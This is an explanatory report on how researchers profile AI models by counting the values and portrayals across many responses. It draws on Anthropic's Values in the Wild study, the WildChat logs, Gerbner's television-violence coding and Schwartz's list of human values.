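# Measuring the Values and Portrayals in Large Collections of AI Responses

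## What does it mean to profile a model by many of its responses?

People often ask AI models questions that have no single right answer. When someone asks whether to take a job offer, the reply might focus on the salary, the chance to learn something new, the risk of leaving a secure job, or the effect on a partner and children. A reply of ordinary length cannot give all of these equal room, so what it puts first and what it leaves out amount to a judgement about what matters, even when every sentence sounds neutral. The same is true of small practical requests. *Values in the wild*, a plain-language summary of research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a user who wants help with an email apologising for a mistake. The draft can stress accountability or protect the user's reputation.

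One such reply reveals little about the model behind it. But people ask a popular model the job question many times, in different wordings, and its replies may lean the same way each time. Profiling a model means looking for such leanings. Researchers collect many responses, label what each one contains, count the labels, and compare the counts with those from another source.

### Values, portrayals and patterns

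An *expressed value* is a consideration about what is good or important that a response states or acts on. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind Anthropic's summary, includes an example where counting values that are acted on but not stated changes the result. A user asked a chatbot to shorten the product titles of some plastic chili peppers and a fake mousse cake, and the chatbot did little more than supply shorter titles. The researchers' labelling procedure found four values in the exchange: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. A stricter version of the procedure, which accepts only values put into words, found none.

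Both results describe the model's responses, not its inner states. Huang and colleagues judge values from observable responses and make no claim about intrinsic properties of the model, and this report uses the term in the same way. In this sense, a safety leaflet expresses caution even though it has no feelings. A later section covers the separate question of whether the values in a response belong to the model at all or to the user who asked for them.

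A *portrayal* is the way a response presents a person, group, place, institution or issue. Career advice, for example, might present the employer as a partner or an adversary, and the person asking as a breadwinner or someone with a talent to develop.

A *value profile* summarises how often, and in what combinations, a model's responses express different values. It is one sort of *aggregate pattern*, a regularity in a collection of responses that no single response can show, such as a frequency, an absence or a difference between groups. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sent the request "Write a metaphor about time" to 25 models and collected 50 replies from each. The 1,250 replies fell into two main clusters, a larger one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. There is nothing wrong with any one reply that calls time a river, and a reader would notice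 the sameness only by comparing many replies.

In *single-response judging*, by contrast, an evaluator looks at each response on its own and gives a verdict, such as harmful or harmless. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) did this in *WildChat*, running two automatic toxicity detectors over every turn of about a million chatbot conversations. At least one detector flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's turns, and both flagged 2.50%. Such verdicts can also be added up to show aggregate patterns. For example, the share of toxic chatbot turns fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. But the totals cover only what the evaluator checked for in each turn. A toxicity detector doesn't flag a response for mentioning a river, so its totals wouldn't show how often rivers appear.

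Some differences between models are also too small to see in one response, even for an evaluator who knows what to look for. *Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, July 2026) places each conversation on a scale from deference to caution. The average for Opus 4.7 is 0.24 standard deviations toward caution from the overall mean, and the average for Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 toward deference. If positions on the scale follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about six times in ten. The study had roughly 100,000 conversations per model, which is enough to detect the difference easily.

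### Conversation logs and fixed prompts

The responses come from two kinds of source. *Conversation logs* are records of real exchanges between users and a deployed model. They show what users actually ask and what responses they get, including follow-up questions and odd cases that no tester would have invented. Companies keep most logs private, so outside researchers depend on a few public sets, of which WildChat is among the best known.

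To build it, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users needed no account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the chatbots produced 1,039,785 public conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses, in 68 languages, with English making up 53% of the turns. The team later released an expanded set of 4.8 million conversations.

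Logs also reflect who used the service. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that more than a third of the roughly 500,000 English conversations in WildChat's first release involve making up fiction, and that heavy users account for a notable share of it. One user revised the same time-travel story, about a news editor named Meredith Lexington, in more than 30 conversations, so a simple count of plots would record that person's taste more than 30 times. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in the larger release's daily traffic late in the period, much of it not conversation. It therefore uses only the data from before September 2024, and it also drops 677,000 conversations from addresses that probably belong to shared networks.

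A single set of logs therefore doesn't represent AI use in general. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, compared seven public collections, some from free chatbots, some from conversations that users chose to share, and one from paid workers following instructions. They trained a classifier to guess which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. Differences in subject matter explain only a little of this. When Suh and Chang selected subsets from three pairs of collections with the same mix of topics, tasks, follow-ups and lengths, the classifier's accuracy fell by just three to six percentage points.

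This makes it hard to compare models. If one model's logs contain more talk of family than another's, the model may bring family up more, or its users may. In a *fixed-prompt collection*, researchers avoid this problem by writing the prompts themselves and sending the same ones, or versions that differ in one planned respect, many times. The time metaphors came from such a collection. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, put 55 items from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in many countries, to a Claude model, both as direct survey questions and as requests for advice. Because the researchers choose the wording, a difference between two models' answers cannot come from the users. Researchers can also use fixed prompts before a model's release, when logs do not yet exist.

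Tests of this type are less realistic than ordinary use. People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a survey, and Huang and colleagues complain that such tests often fail to establish any relevance to real use. Pourdavood's advice scenarios are one attempt to make the prompts more realistic. Anthropicworked from conversation logs instead, and used statistical controls for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user had expressed, so as to compare models on roughly similar requests. These controls help only with the differences that the researchers thought to measure, and Suh and Chang's result suggests that others remain.

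### Labelling the responses

Researchers have to decide on categories before they can count anything. In *top-down coding* they fix the categories in advance, often by borrowing from a survey or a theory, as Pourdavood did. In *bottom-up coding* they build the categories from the responses. Huang and colleagues had a language model write its own label of one to four words for each value it found, then grouped the 3,307 different labels that resulted. Bottom-up coding can reveal things researchers didn't expect, while top-down coding makes it easier to compare studies and to notice what is missing. Researchers can also combine the two. For the 2026 study, Anthropic condensed the 3,307 labels into 339 broader values and used these as a fixed list.

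A *codebook* is the written list of categories and the rules for applying them. Huang and colleagues, for example, wanted to exclude conversations that were mainly factual, so they wrote a four-level scale with sample questions for each level. Asking for the capital of France is purely objective, asking for a workout routine for particular goals is mostly subjective, and asking "Should I change careers?" is purely subjective. Without samples like these, two coders could easily classify the same conversation differently.

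A *machine coder* is a language model that applies the codebook in place of human readers. Large studies are hard to do without one. The 2026 study marked 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations, which required about 105 million separate decisions. Researchers also use machine coders for privacy, because users of a commercial chatbot have not agreed to let researchers read their conversations. In both Anthropic studies the machine coder was a Claude model, and Huang and colleagues concede that such a coder may be predisposed to find helpfulness in another Claude model's replies.

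Finally, a count needs a *baseline* for comparison, such as human writing, another model, real-world statistics or chance. The choice changes what a finding means. When Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 leans toward caution, the baseline is the average of all the Claude conversations in the sample. Opus 4.7 could be more cautious than that average and still be less cautious than a human adviser. A human baseline would show whether it is, and a survey such as the one Pourdavood used already comes with human answers.

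### Three replies coded by hand

A small invented case shows how the pieces fit together. A user writes that a new company wants to hire them at a higher salary, and asks whether to go. Three replies come back:

- Reply A: "What matters most is security. Higher pay buys you some of that, so it is a good reason to move."
- Reply B: "Ask first where you would learn more. The pay matters too, but a risk is worth taking when it helps you grow."
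- Reply C: "Put security first and find out how stable the new company is. Higher pay is a bad reason to take a risk, and risks at work seldom end well."

The codebook lists six considerations: pay, security, growth, risk-taking, family, and the usefulness of the work to other people. For each reply the coder notes which of them it mentions, which one it puts first, which it approves or disapproves of, and which it links together, where a link means that the reply treats one consideration as a means to another or as a reason for or against it. (These questions adapt a scheme that the media researcher George Gerbner used to study television.)

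| Reply | Mentions | Puts first | Approves of | Disapproves of | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | security, pay | security | security, pay | none | pay and security |
| B | growth, pay, risk-taking | growth | growth, pay, risk-taking | none | risk-taking and growth |
| C | security, pay, risk-taking | security | security | pay, risk-taking | pay and risk-taking |

Even here the coder has to make decisions. "The pay matters too" could count as approval of pay or as a bare mention. The table treats it as approval, and a stricter rule would remove it. Adding up the rows gives the counts:

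| Consideration | Mentioned | Put first | Approved | Disapproved | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Growth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk-taking | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Family | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usefulness to others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pay is the only consideration that appears in all three replies, but it never comes first, while security does so twice. Counting mentions alone would therefore make this model's career advice look as if it were mostly about money. It would also hide the fact that the two replies that mention risk-taking reach opposite verdicts on it. Recording the links between considerations also shows that Reply A treats pay as a means to security, while Reply C treats it as a temptation to take a risk.

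The two rows of zeros appear only because the codebook already included family and usefulness to others. Bottom-up coding of these three replies would have produced a list of four considerations, with no sign that anything was missing. An evaluator reading one reply at a time would also be unlikely to object to the omissions, since short advice about a job doesn't need to mention children.

Whether the zeros mean anything depends on the baseline and on the number of replies. Suppose human advisers mention family in half of their answers to this question, and a model does the same, with each reply independent of the others. The chance that three replies in a row all omit family is then one in eight, which is unremarkable, but for twenty in a row it is less than one in a million.

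## How did media researchers code the world shown by television?

The columns in the job-advice table come from George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania who began a long study of American television drama in the late 1960s. Gerbner wanted to know what a whole season of stories had in common. One thriller in which a man attacks a woman doesn't make a pattern, but if men attack women in story after story, and the women seldom hit back, a regular viewer sees a ranking of who is strong and who is weak, even if no scriptwriter intended one.

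In a 1969 paper, *Toward "Cultural Indicators"*, Gerbner proposed four questions to ask of any large body of messages and paired each with a measure.

| Question | Measure | What the researcher records | Column in the job-advice table |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists? | Attention | How often something appears at all | Mentions |
| What is important? | Emphasis | How prominent it is when it appears | Puts first |
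| What is right or wrong? | Tendency | Whether it appears in a good or a bad light | Approves of, disapproves of |
| What is related to what? | Structure | Which things appear together, and how | Links |

Gerbner called the method *message system analysis*. The message system is everything a medium sends to a community, taken together. Coders can't answer the fourth question from separate totals. Suppose they report that a third of the characters are women and a third get hurt. Every victim might be a woman, or none might be. To find out, coders have to record sex and injury together for each character.

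### A week of television every year

Gerbner first applied the method for the US National Commission on the Causes and Prevention of Violence, and the work continued as the Cultural Indicators project. *Trends in Network Television Drama and Viewer Conceptions of Social Reality, 1967-1979* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) describes the procedure. Each year, usually in the autumn, the team videotaped a week of drama on the three national networks, covering prime time and the weekend hours when children watched. Series, films and cartoons counted as drama. To check that one week could represent a year, the team compared it with a sample of 365 programmes, one chosen at random for each day. The two samples did not differ significantly in their mix of networks, formats, story types, or comic and serious programmes. By 1979 the team had data on 1,674 programmes and 4,785 major characters.

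Coders filled in records for three kinds of unit: the programme, the character and the violent episode. An episode was a scene of violence among the same participants, so a new attacker meant a new episode. The codebook defined violence as physical force that hurts or kills, or a credible threat of it. Slapstick, accidents and natural disasters counted, but insults and idle threats did not. Accidents counted because in fiction they happen only when a writer puts them in, and the writer also chooses the victims.

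Between 12 and 16 coders worked on each week's sample, after about four weeks of training. They practised in pairs on the same ten programmes, which the project's staff had already coded. The staff went over the disagreements with them and sometimes rewrote the instructions. Two pairs then coded each programme in the sample independently. If one pair's records looked erratic, the project used the other pair's. This had been necessary only twice by 1980.

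Gerbner and colleagues did not measure reliability by the simple percentage of agreement, because coders agree on many things by luck. They used a coefficient that corrects for this:

coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each label three quarters of the characters male. If they guessed at random in those proportions, they would agree 62.5% of the time and disagree 37.5%. If they actually disagree on 10% of the characters, the coefficient is 1 − 10/37.5, or about 0.73, well below their raw agreement of 90%.

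From 1969 to 1976, the coefficient was 0.93 for a character's sex, 0.75 for the number of violent actions, 0.69 for whether a character was good or bad, and 0.57 for social class. In 1979, the coefficient for good or bad fell to 0.57. So the coders identified who was on the screen quite reliably, but they judged less reliably how the story portrayed that person, which is the subject of Gerbner's third question.

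### What the counts showed

About 80% of the programmes from 1967 to 1979 contained violence, and the average programme had about five violent episodes. The share ranged from 73% to 89% a year, but the differences between years were not statistically significant. Children's weekend daytime programmes, many of them cartoons, were the most violent, averaging 17.6 violent episodes an hour, compared with 5.2 in prime time.

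These figures compare groups of television characters with each other. Television is also far more violent than real life. In the 1979 sample, 63% of the major characters committed or suffered violence in a single week of programmes. But real life is an odd baseline for drama, because writers choose eventful stories. Comparisons between groups of characters avoid this problem, because the same dramatic conventions apply to all of them.

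For those comparisons the team used a risk ratio, which compares the number of characters in a group who hurt others with the number who got hurt, dividing the larger number by the smaller. Men were more often involved in violence than women, but women who were involved were much more likely to be victims. Young boys were the only male group among the ten with the worst odds. Only two groups, old men and "bad" women, hurt others more often than others hurt them. The risk ratio applies Gerbner's fourth question, and it reflects the ranking of strong and weak more closely than any count of fights could.

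The choice of measure could also affect whether television seemed to have become less violent. Gerbner's chapter in Comstock and Rubinstein's *Television and Social Behavior*, a report prepared for the US Surgeon General, compares 1967 with 1969, a period when the networks were under pressure to reduce violence. The share of leading characters involved in killing fell from two in ten to one in twenty, but the rate of violent episodes stayed at about eight an hour.

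Partly for this reason the project combined several measures into a Violence Index:

index = %P + 2(R/P) + 2(R/H) + %V + %K

Here %P is the percentage of programmes with any violence, R/P and R/H are the numbers of violent episodes per programme and per hour, %V is the percentage of characters involved in violence, and %K is the percentage involved in killing. For 1979 the sum was roughly 81 + 10 + 16 + 63 + 4, or 174, down from 183 the year before.

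Critics complained that the index added together unlike quantities and that its weights were arbitrary. Gerbner and colleagues responded with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the parts of an index rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.89 for prime time but 0.66 for weekend daytime, because killing was rarer where violent acts were more frequent. They also noted that doubling the two rates raised alpha by about 0.05. This is a weak defence of the weights, because a high alpha does not justify counting one more episode an hour as much as two more violent programmes in every hundred.

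A single figure can also hide opposite changes. The prime-time index was 153 in both 1978 and 1979, but the early evening, formerly protected as a "family hour", rose from 116 to 156 while the late evening fell from 180 to 150. A chatbot's value profile can hide changes in the same way if it averages over tasks or languages in which values are shifting in different directions.

### Content and its effects

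Coding programs doesn't show whether television changed anyone's mind. Gerbner studied that question separately through *cultivation analysis*, which tests whether people who watch a great deal come to believe the real world is like the one on television. Gerbner and four co-authors describe the method in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Researchers first use the content data to find where television's world differs from the real one. They then ask a sample of people about the real world, without asking for opinions about television. Finally, they compare heavy and light viewers who are otherwise similar to see whether the heavy viewers more often give the "television answer".

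In the 1980 report, older people who watched more television were more likely to believe, wrongly, that the elderly are the most frequent victims of crime. Heavy viewing was also associated with more mistrust of other people among white respondents and less among non-white respondents, who were more mistrustful to begin with. Gerbner and colleagues call this convergence *mainstreaming*.

But heavy and light viewers may differ for other reasons. For example, fearful people may stay at home and watch more television. The 2002 chapter calls the question of which comes first misleading, because people are born into a world that already has television, and viewing both shapes and reflects how they live. That may well be true, but it makes the causal claim hard to test.

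McGraw Hill's textbook page *Cultivation Analysis* quotes the television scholar Horace Newcomb, who raised a different doubt. He argued that viewers may take different meanings from the same programme, and he had seen no evidence that television's messages shared a single intent. Gerbner and his co-authors accept that readings differ, but reply that they are looking for what remains when the individual differences cancel out. This dispute is about audiences, so it doesn't affect the count of how many women got hurt.

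### Counting acts without their stories

An objection from literary criticism does apply to the counts. Cawelti (1975), in *Myths of Violence in American Popular Culture*, argued that most studies of violence treat it as a simple act of aggression that can be separated from its moral and dramatic context. Cawelti thought this approach might work for news reports but was a poor way to treat westerns and detective stories. If an outlaw shoots a farmer in the first scene of a western and a sheriff shoots the outlaw in the last, coders count each shooting as one episode, though the point of the story is the difference between them.

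Gerbner and colleagues agree that fighting back against brutality is not the same as committing it. They reply that formulaic drama uses violence mainly to show who has power, and that subtle differences in meaning hardly affect the overall pattern. A character who gets hurt is shown to be vulnerable, however the plot presents the injury.

This answer works well for risk ratios. If women lose most of the fights, that remains true whatever reasons each script gives. It works much less well for studying what television portrays approvingly, because the coder then needs to know the sheriff's motive. Gerbner's scheme includes such judgements under "tendency", but coders agreed less on them than on other items.

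Later work suggests that the difficulty is real but manageable. In *Documenting the "Mediated Message"*, an essay on content analysis, Scharrer recalls asking coders to rate how sexy and how attractive the characters in video game advertisements were, each on a five-point scale. Pairs of coders agreed 66% and 70% of the time, the lowest figures among 27 variables. But in another study, coders who judged whether a violent commercial was meant to be funny reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88. Scharrer thinks the yes-or-no form of the question probably helped. Scharrer also reads selected passages closely alongside the counts. In newspaper coverage of Hillary Clinton's first Senate campaign, only 4.3% of the negative statements implied that it was audacious for Clinton to run at all. They would look negligible in a frequency table, but they included some of the most vivid criticism in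 the sample.

### What carries over to AI

The four questions apply to chatbot responses with little change, as the job-advice example showed, and so do double coding and the correction for chance. Cawelti's objection also applies. A response that mentions obedience to warn against it should not count as favouring obedience.

The sampling is harder to apply to chatbots. Three networks broadcast a fixed schedule, so Gerbner's team could tape all the drama in a given week. A chatbot produces text only when somebody asks for it, so there is no complete week of output independent of the requests. Conversation logs and fixed-prompt collections are both partial substitutes.

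Chatbot audiences also differ from television audiences. Gerbner compared trends in television content to the average national temperature, which may not match what any one person feels but describes what the country as a whole absorbs. The comparison relied on millions of people watching the same programmes, and on Gerbner's view that most of them watched at set times, whatever was on. Chatbot users choose their subject, and few of them see the same text. Someone who uses a chatbot only to fix spreadsheets will not read its stories, however consistently it portrays heroines in them.

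People can still receive the same message without reading the same words. For example, users who ask different models for a metaphor about time will often get a river. A researcher studying AI has to show that a pattern recurs across different requests before treating it as part of a shared environment. Gerbner had to ask people how many hours of television they watched on an average day, whereas a researcher with AI logs has the exact text that each user received.

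Studies that apply Gerbner's full scheme to AI output are hard to find. Recent work that cites Gerbner tends to study cultivation or use AI as a research instrument. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) examines whether social media feeds change how users write. For *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps* (2026), researchers had AI agents answer attitude surveys as film characters. They found that the films sharpened contrasts between men and women, and suggest that models trained on such material may inherit these contrasts. Coding the models' own stories could test this. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports some evidence that AI wording spreads into human speech, but this too is an effect on people rather than a measure of what AI output portrays.

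Researchers who code AI output have mostly answered Gerbner's questions separately. Huang and colleagues answered the first, what exists, by collecting 3,307 value labels. A list like this does not show which values have priority in the responses or which values go together.

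## How are values found and counted in real conversations?

Huang and colleagues drew their list of values from a random sample of 700,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The conversations came from the Free and Pro plans between 18 and 25 February 2025. About 91% of them involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results describe a model from that period.

### From conversations to labels

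The team used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to sort the sample on the codebook's four-level scale. They kept the conversations in the two subjective levels, 308,210 or 44% of the sample, and excluded the mainly factual ones.

The scale depends on whether someone could check the answer against a definite standard. Many requests have no such standard but don't raise what most people would call a question of values. Asking how to structure a software application counts as subjective because a good answer depends on the user's needs. The request to shorten the product titles of the plastic chili peppers and the fake mousse cake also counted as subjective. The filter therefore lets in a lot of technical and commercial work, which probably helps explain which values were most common.

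Claude 3.5 Sonnet then looked for values in the model's replies. The prompt listed places to look: where a reply helps users pursue something they care about, where it adds a consideration they had not mentioned, where it redirects a request, and where its choices or framing favour something. If a user complains that their job isn't the one they signed up for, a reply that suggests reshaping the role would get the label "personal agency", and one that suggests using the situation to learn new skills would get "professional growth".

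To protect privacy, the team used a stricter rule for users' values and counted only those that users stated outright. If someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion writes that the reunion should strengthen family bonds, the coder records "family bonds", but it doesn't infer a concern for poorer relatives because the user mentions prices.

Sonnet also classified how each reply treated the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance, with a separate label for conversations where the user expressed no values. Any refusal counted as strong resistance. Finally, Haiku identified the task.

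Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a conversation from the public WildChat dataset. A user asks for proof that Islam forbids foreign-exchange trading. The chatbot replies that scholars disagree and recommends consulting one. The user insists and gets much the same answer. The coder found four values in the replies (epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise) and two in the user's messages (religious conviction and adherence to Islamic law). It classified the replies as neutral acknowledgement. Another coder could reasonably have chosen mild resistance, because the chatbot twice did not provide the proof the user asked for.

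The coder could also answer "none". Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a machine coder without this option will produce an answer for every conversation. For example, a coder asked about users' attitudes to running might label someone as disliking running just because they asked for book recommendations.

### From labels to groups

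The result was a long list of short labels, many of them close in meaning. To sort them, the team used an *embedding* model, which converts text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, where "honesty" lies near "truthfulness" and far from "thrift".

*K-means clustering* then finds groups of neighbouring points. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres on the map. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose four labels lie along a line at positions 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the program starts with centres at 1 and 2. The points at 2, 9 and 10 are nearest to the second centre, so it moves to their average, 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the first centre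 and switches to it. The centres end up at 1.5 and 9.5, with two labels each.

K-means grouped the labels into neighbourhoods. For each neighbourhood, a language model proposed names for broader categories, merged the ones that overlapped, and assigned every label to a category. It then renamed each category to fit the labels assigned to it. The same procedure grouped these categories into still broader ones. Finally, the researchers reviewed every category and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong.

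The taxonomy has four levels, with 3,307 values at the bottom, then 266 groups, 26 groups and 5 groups. The team chose the number of levels and the number of groups at the top, so the number five is not a finding about Claude. The program's target sizes shrank by the same factor at each level. With three steps from 3,307 to 5, that factor is the cube root of 5/3,307, or about 0.115, which would give middle levels of about 380 and 44 groups. The actual middle levels are smaller, presumably because the language model merged many overlapping categories.

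The lower levels keep distinctions that a short list would lose. For example, autonomy appears as personal autonomy, team autonomy at work, patient autonomy in healthcare and learner autonomy in education. But the map groups values only by what their labels mean, so two values that often occur in the same replies can end up in different groups.

### What the privacy rules leave out

Nobody on the team read the Claude.ai conversations. They used Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues designed for studying private conversation logs and described in *Clio* (2024). A model extracts an attribute of each conversation, such as its topic, and the tool embeds the results and clusters them. A model then describes each cluster, and the tool arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. The tool has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according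 to an update on the web page for Anthropic's plain-language summary, also titled *Clio* (2024).

To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models that extract attributes and describe clusters to leave out private details. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details about a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio also drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For example, it would drop a cluster of fifty conversations about the same unusual worry if they all came from one account.

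Readers can sometimes infer a small cluster even when a tool withholds it. If a tool sorts 100 conversations by the user's frustration and reports 70% as low and 29% as medium, the remaining conversation must be high. Anthropic, which gives this example, does not count it as a breach unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. In 2026, the company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published clusters. The specialists identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by other researchers, also tests whether such tools can leak private information.

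These protections limit what researchers can find. Huang and colleagues removed values that appeared in only one or a few conversations, so the 3,307 values are those that met the minimum, and a higher minimum would shorten the list. The tool also releases totals instead of individual records, so the team could normally compare only two attributes at a time, such as the user's values and the model's. To study those two along with the type of response, they needed a second sample of 1.5 million conversations, which they first split by response type.

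### The most common values

The five groups at the top of the taxonomy divide up all the mentions of values in Claude's replies as follows.

| Group | Share of mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality and getting results |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | knowledge, logic and careful reasoning |
| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community and fairness |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security and preventing harm |
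| Personal | 11.1% | growth, self-expression and wellbeing |

More than half of the mentions are therefore practical or epistemic. The individual values, which Huang and colleagues report as shares of the subjective conversations, have a similar emphasis.

| Value | In Claude's replies | Stated by users |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% | not in top ten |
| professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| transparency | 17.4% | not in top ten |
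| clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| technical excellence | 6.1% | not in top ten |
| authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| analytical rigor | 5.5% | not in top ten |
| accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| directness | not in top ten | 1.5% |
| clear communication | not in top ten | 1.4% |
| simplicity | not in top ten | 1.3% |
| precision | not in top ten | 1.0% |

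The two tables use different denominators. A conversation contains four of Claude's values on average, so 100 conversations contain about 400 mentions. The top five values account for about 95 of those, or nearly 24%.

Three quarters of the other values each appear in less than 0.04% of the 308,210 conversations, or fewer than about 125. These rare values include filial piety, national security and architectural clarity, as well as a few that Anthropic would not want, such as dominance and amorality.

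Many of these rarer values are specific to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" appears unusually often in relationship advice, for example, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Common values are spread more evenly across tasks. To measure this, the team divided the standard deviation of each value's frequency across tasks by its average frequency. The lowest result was 1.23, for transparency, so even the most evenly spread value had a standard deviation larger than its average.

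A fair comparison between the values of models and people needs one counting rule for both, but the second table uses a different rule for each. The coder counted values that Claude's replies merely acted on, but counted users' values only when users stated them. This weakens Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Claude's values are concentrated and people's are diverse, which they suggest is because an assistant has one role while its users have many. "Helpfulness" heads Claude's column because nearly any useful reply can count as helpful. When the team counted only the values that Claude's replies stated outright, the figures were much lower and the order changed. Intellectual honesty appeared in 2.6% of conversations, harm prevention in 0.9% and epistemic humility in 0.8%.

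### Support, resistance and mirroring

The two rules also explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Huang and colleagues report that 54.9% of conversations contained no user values, which means 45.1% did, but they later say that 64.3% did. Both statements appear in the first version of the paper and in the version published at COLM, a conference on language models.

The paper doesn't reconcile the 54.9% and 64.3% figures, but the difference probably comes from the prompts. The 54.9% comes from a prompt that accepted only stated values. The 64.3% is the total for all response types except "no values", and the prompt for response types covered values that the user "expresses or strongly implies". About a fifth of the conversations apparently contained values that users implied but didn't state.

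This affects how to read the rates of support and resistance. They are shares of all the subjective conversations, although the paper introduces them with the words "when human values were present". The third column below gives them as shares of the 64.3% of those conversations in which the coder found user values. The last column gives the rate of *mirroring*, the team's term for the same value appearing on both sides of a conversation, as measured in the second sample.

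| Response to the user's values | Share of all subjective conversations | Share of those with user values | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

When users expressed values, Claude's replies supported those values about two thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. Strong support was most typical when users expressed values such as community building. Reframing was typical of conversations about mental health and relationships, where a user might talk about self-improvement or physical attractiveness and Claude might respond with emotional validation. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users sought harmful or explicit material.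 The values these users expressed included rule-breaking and moral nihilism.

The mirroring rates need a baseline, because a common value will sometimes appear on both sides by chance. Users stated authenticity in 3.8% of conversations, and it appeared on both sides in 1.65%. Claude's replies therefore expressed authenticity in about 43% of the conversations where users did, far more than the 6% overall rate that chance would predict. Part of the reason may be the task, since users mentioned authenticity most often when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or job applications, which are supposed to sound authentic. The rate of exactly zero for neutral acknowledgement is suspicious, because clarity appeared in a sixth of all replies and a few matches should have occurred by chance.

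Differences between models can also reflect differences in the tasks people give them. Huang and colleagues collected a smaller sample of 9,218 subjective conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model. It gave strong support in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and strong resistance in 9.5%, compared with 3.0%. They describe Opus as more "values-laden", even on similar tasks, but their figures only partly support this. In creative writing, Opus gave more strong support than the main sample (58.7% to 40.2%) but less strong resistance (7.9% to 9.4%). In software development, it gave less of both. Its higher overall rate of resistance may therefore reflect what people used it for.

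### Starting from a fixed list

Psychologists have been listing human values for decades, and many researchers code AI output with one of their lists. The most popular comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as broad goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. *AI and My Values* (2026) adopts the list partly because Schwartz's theory claims to identify basic goals found in all cultures. There are ten:

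- self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
- achievement and power
- security, conformity and tradition
- benevolence and universalism

A later version divides them into 19. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

Coding with such a list differs from asking for labels. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), a machine coder gets one Schwartz value at a time and rates a response on a scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". As with Huang's prompt, a response can express the value through its intent or attitude without naming it. But the scale can also record opposition, so a reply that warns against blind obedience would score as opposed to conformity. A coder who only lists the values present would have to find another name for what the reply favours.

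A fixed list also puts people and models on the same scale. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives models 242 survey items, each of which counts for or against one or more of Schwartz's ten values. Adding up a model's answers gives a score for each value, which researchers can compare with human respondents' scores.

Schwartz's theory is also useful because it defines which values conflict, which a list of labels written by a model does not. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for ones seeking advice. A machine coder rated each of the 19 values as absent, somewhat relevant or central to each request. The study counted a tension when two central values came from different quarters of Schwartz's circle of values. It found tensions in 23 requests, or 25% of those seeking advice (margin of error 17% to 35%).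 These figures imply that only about 92 of the 10,000 requests sought advice in this sense.

A fixed list can also show which values are missing, as the zeros in the job-advice table did. Huang and colleagues could only list values that occurred, but they later compared their taxonomy with Schwartz's list and found an equivalent for every item, such as intellectual curiosity and playfulness for stimulation. None of Schwartz's values is therefore missing altogether, though the comparison doesn't show how often each one appears.

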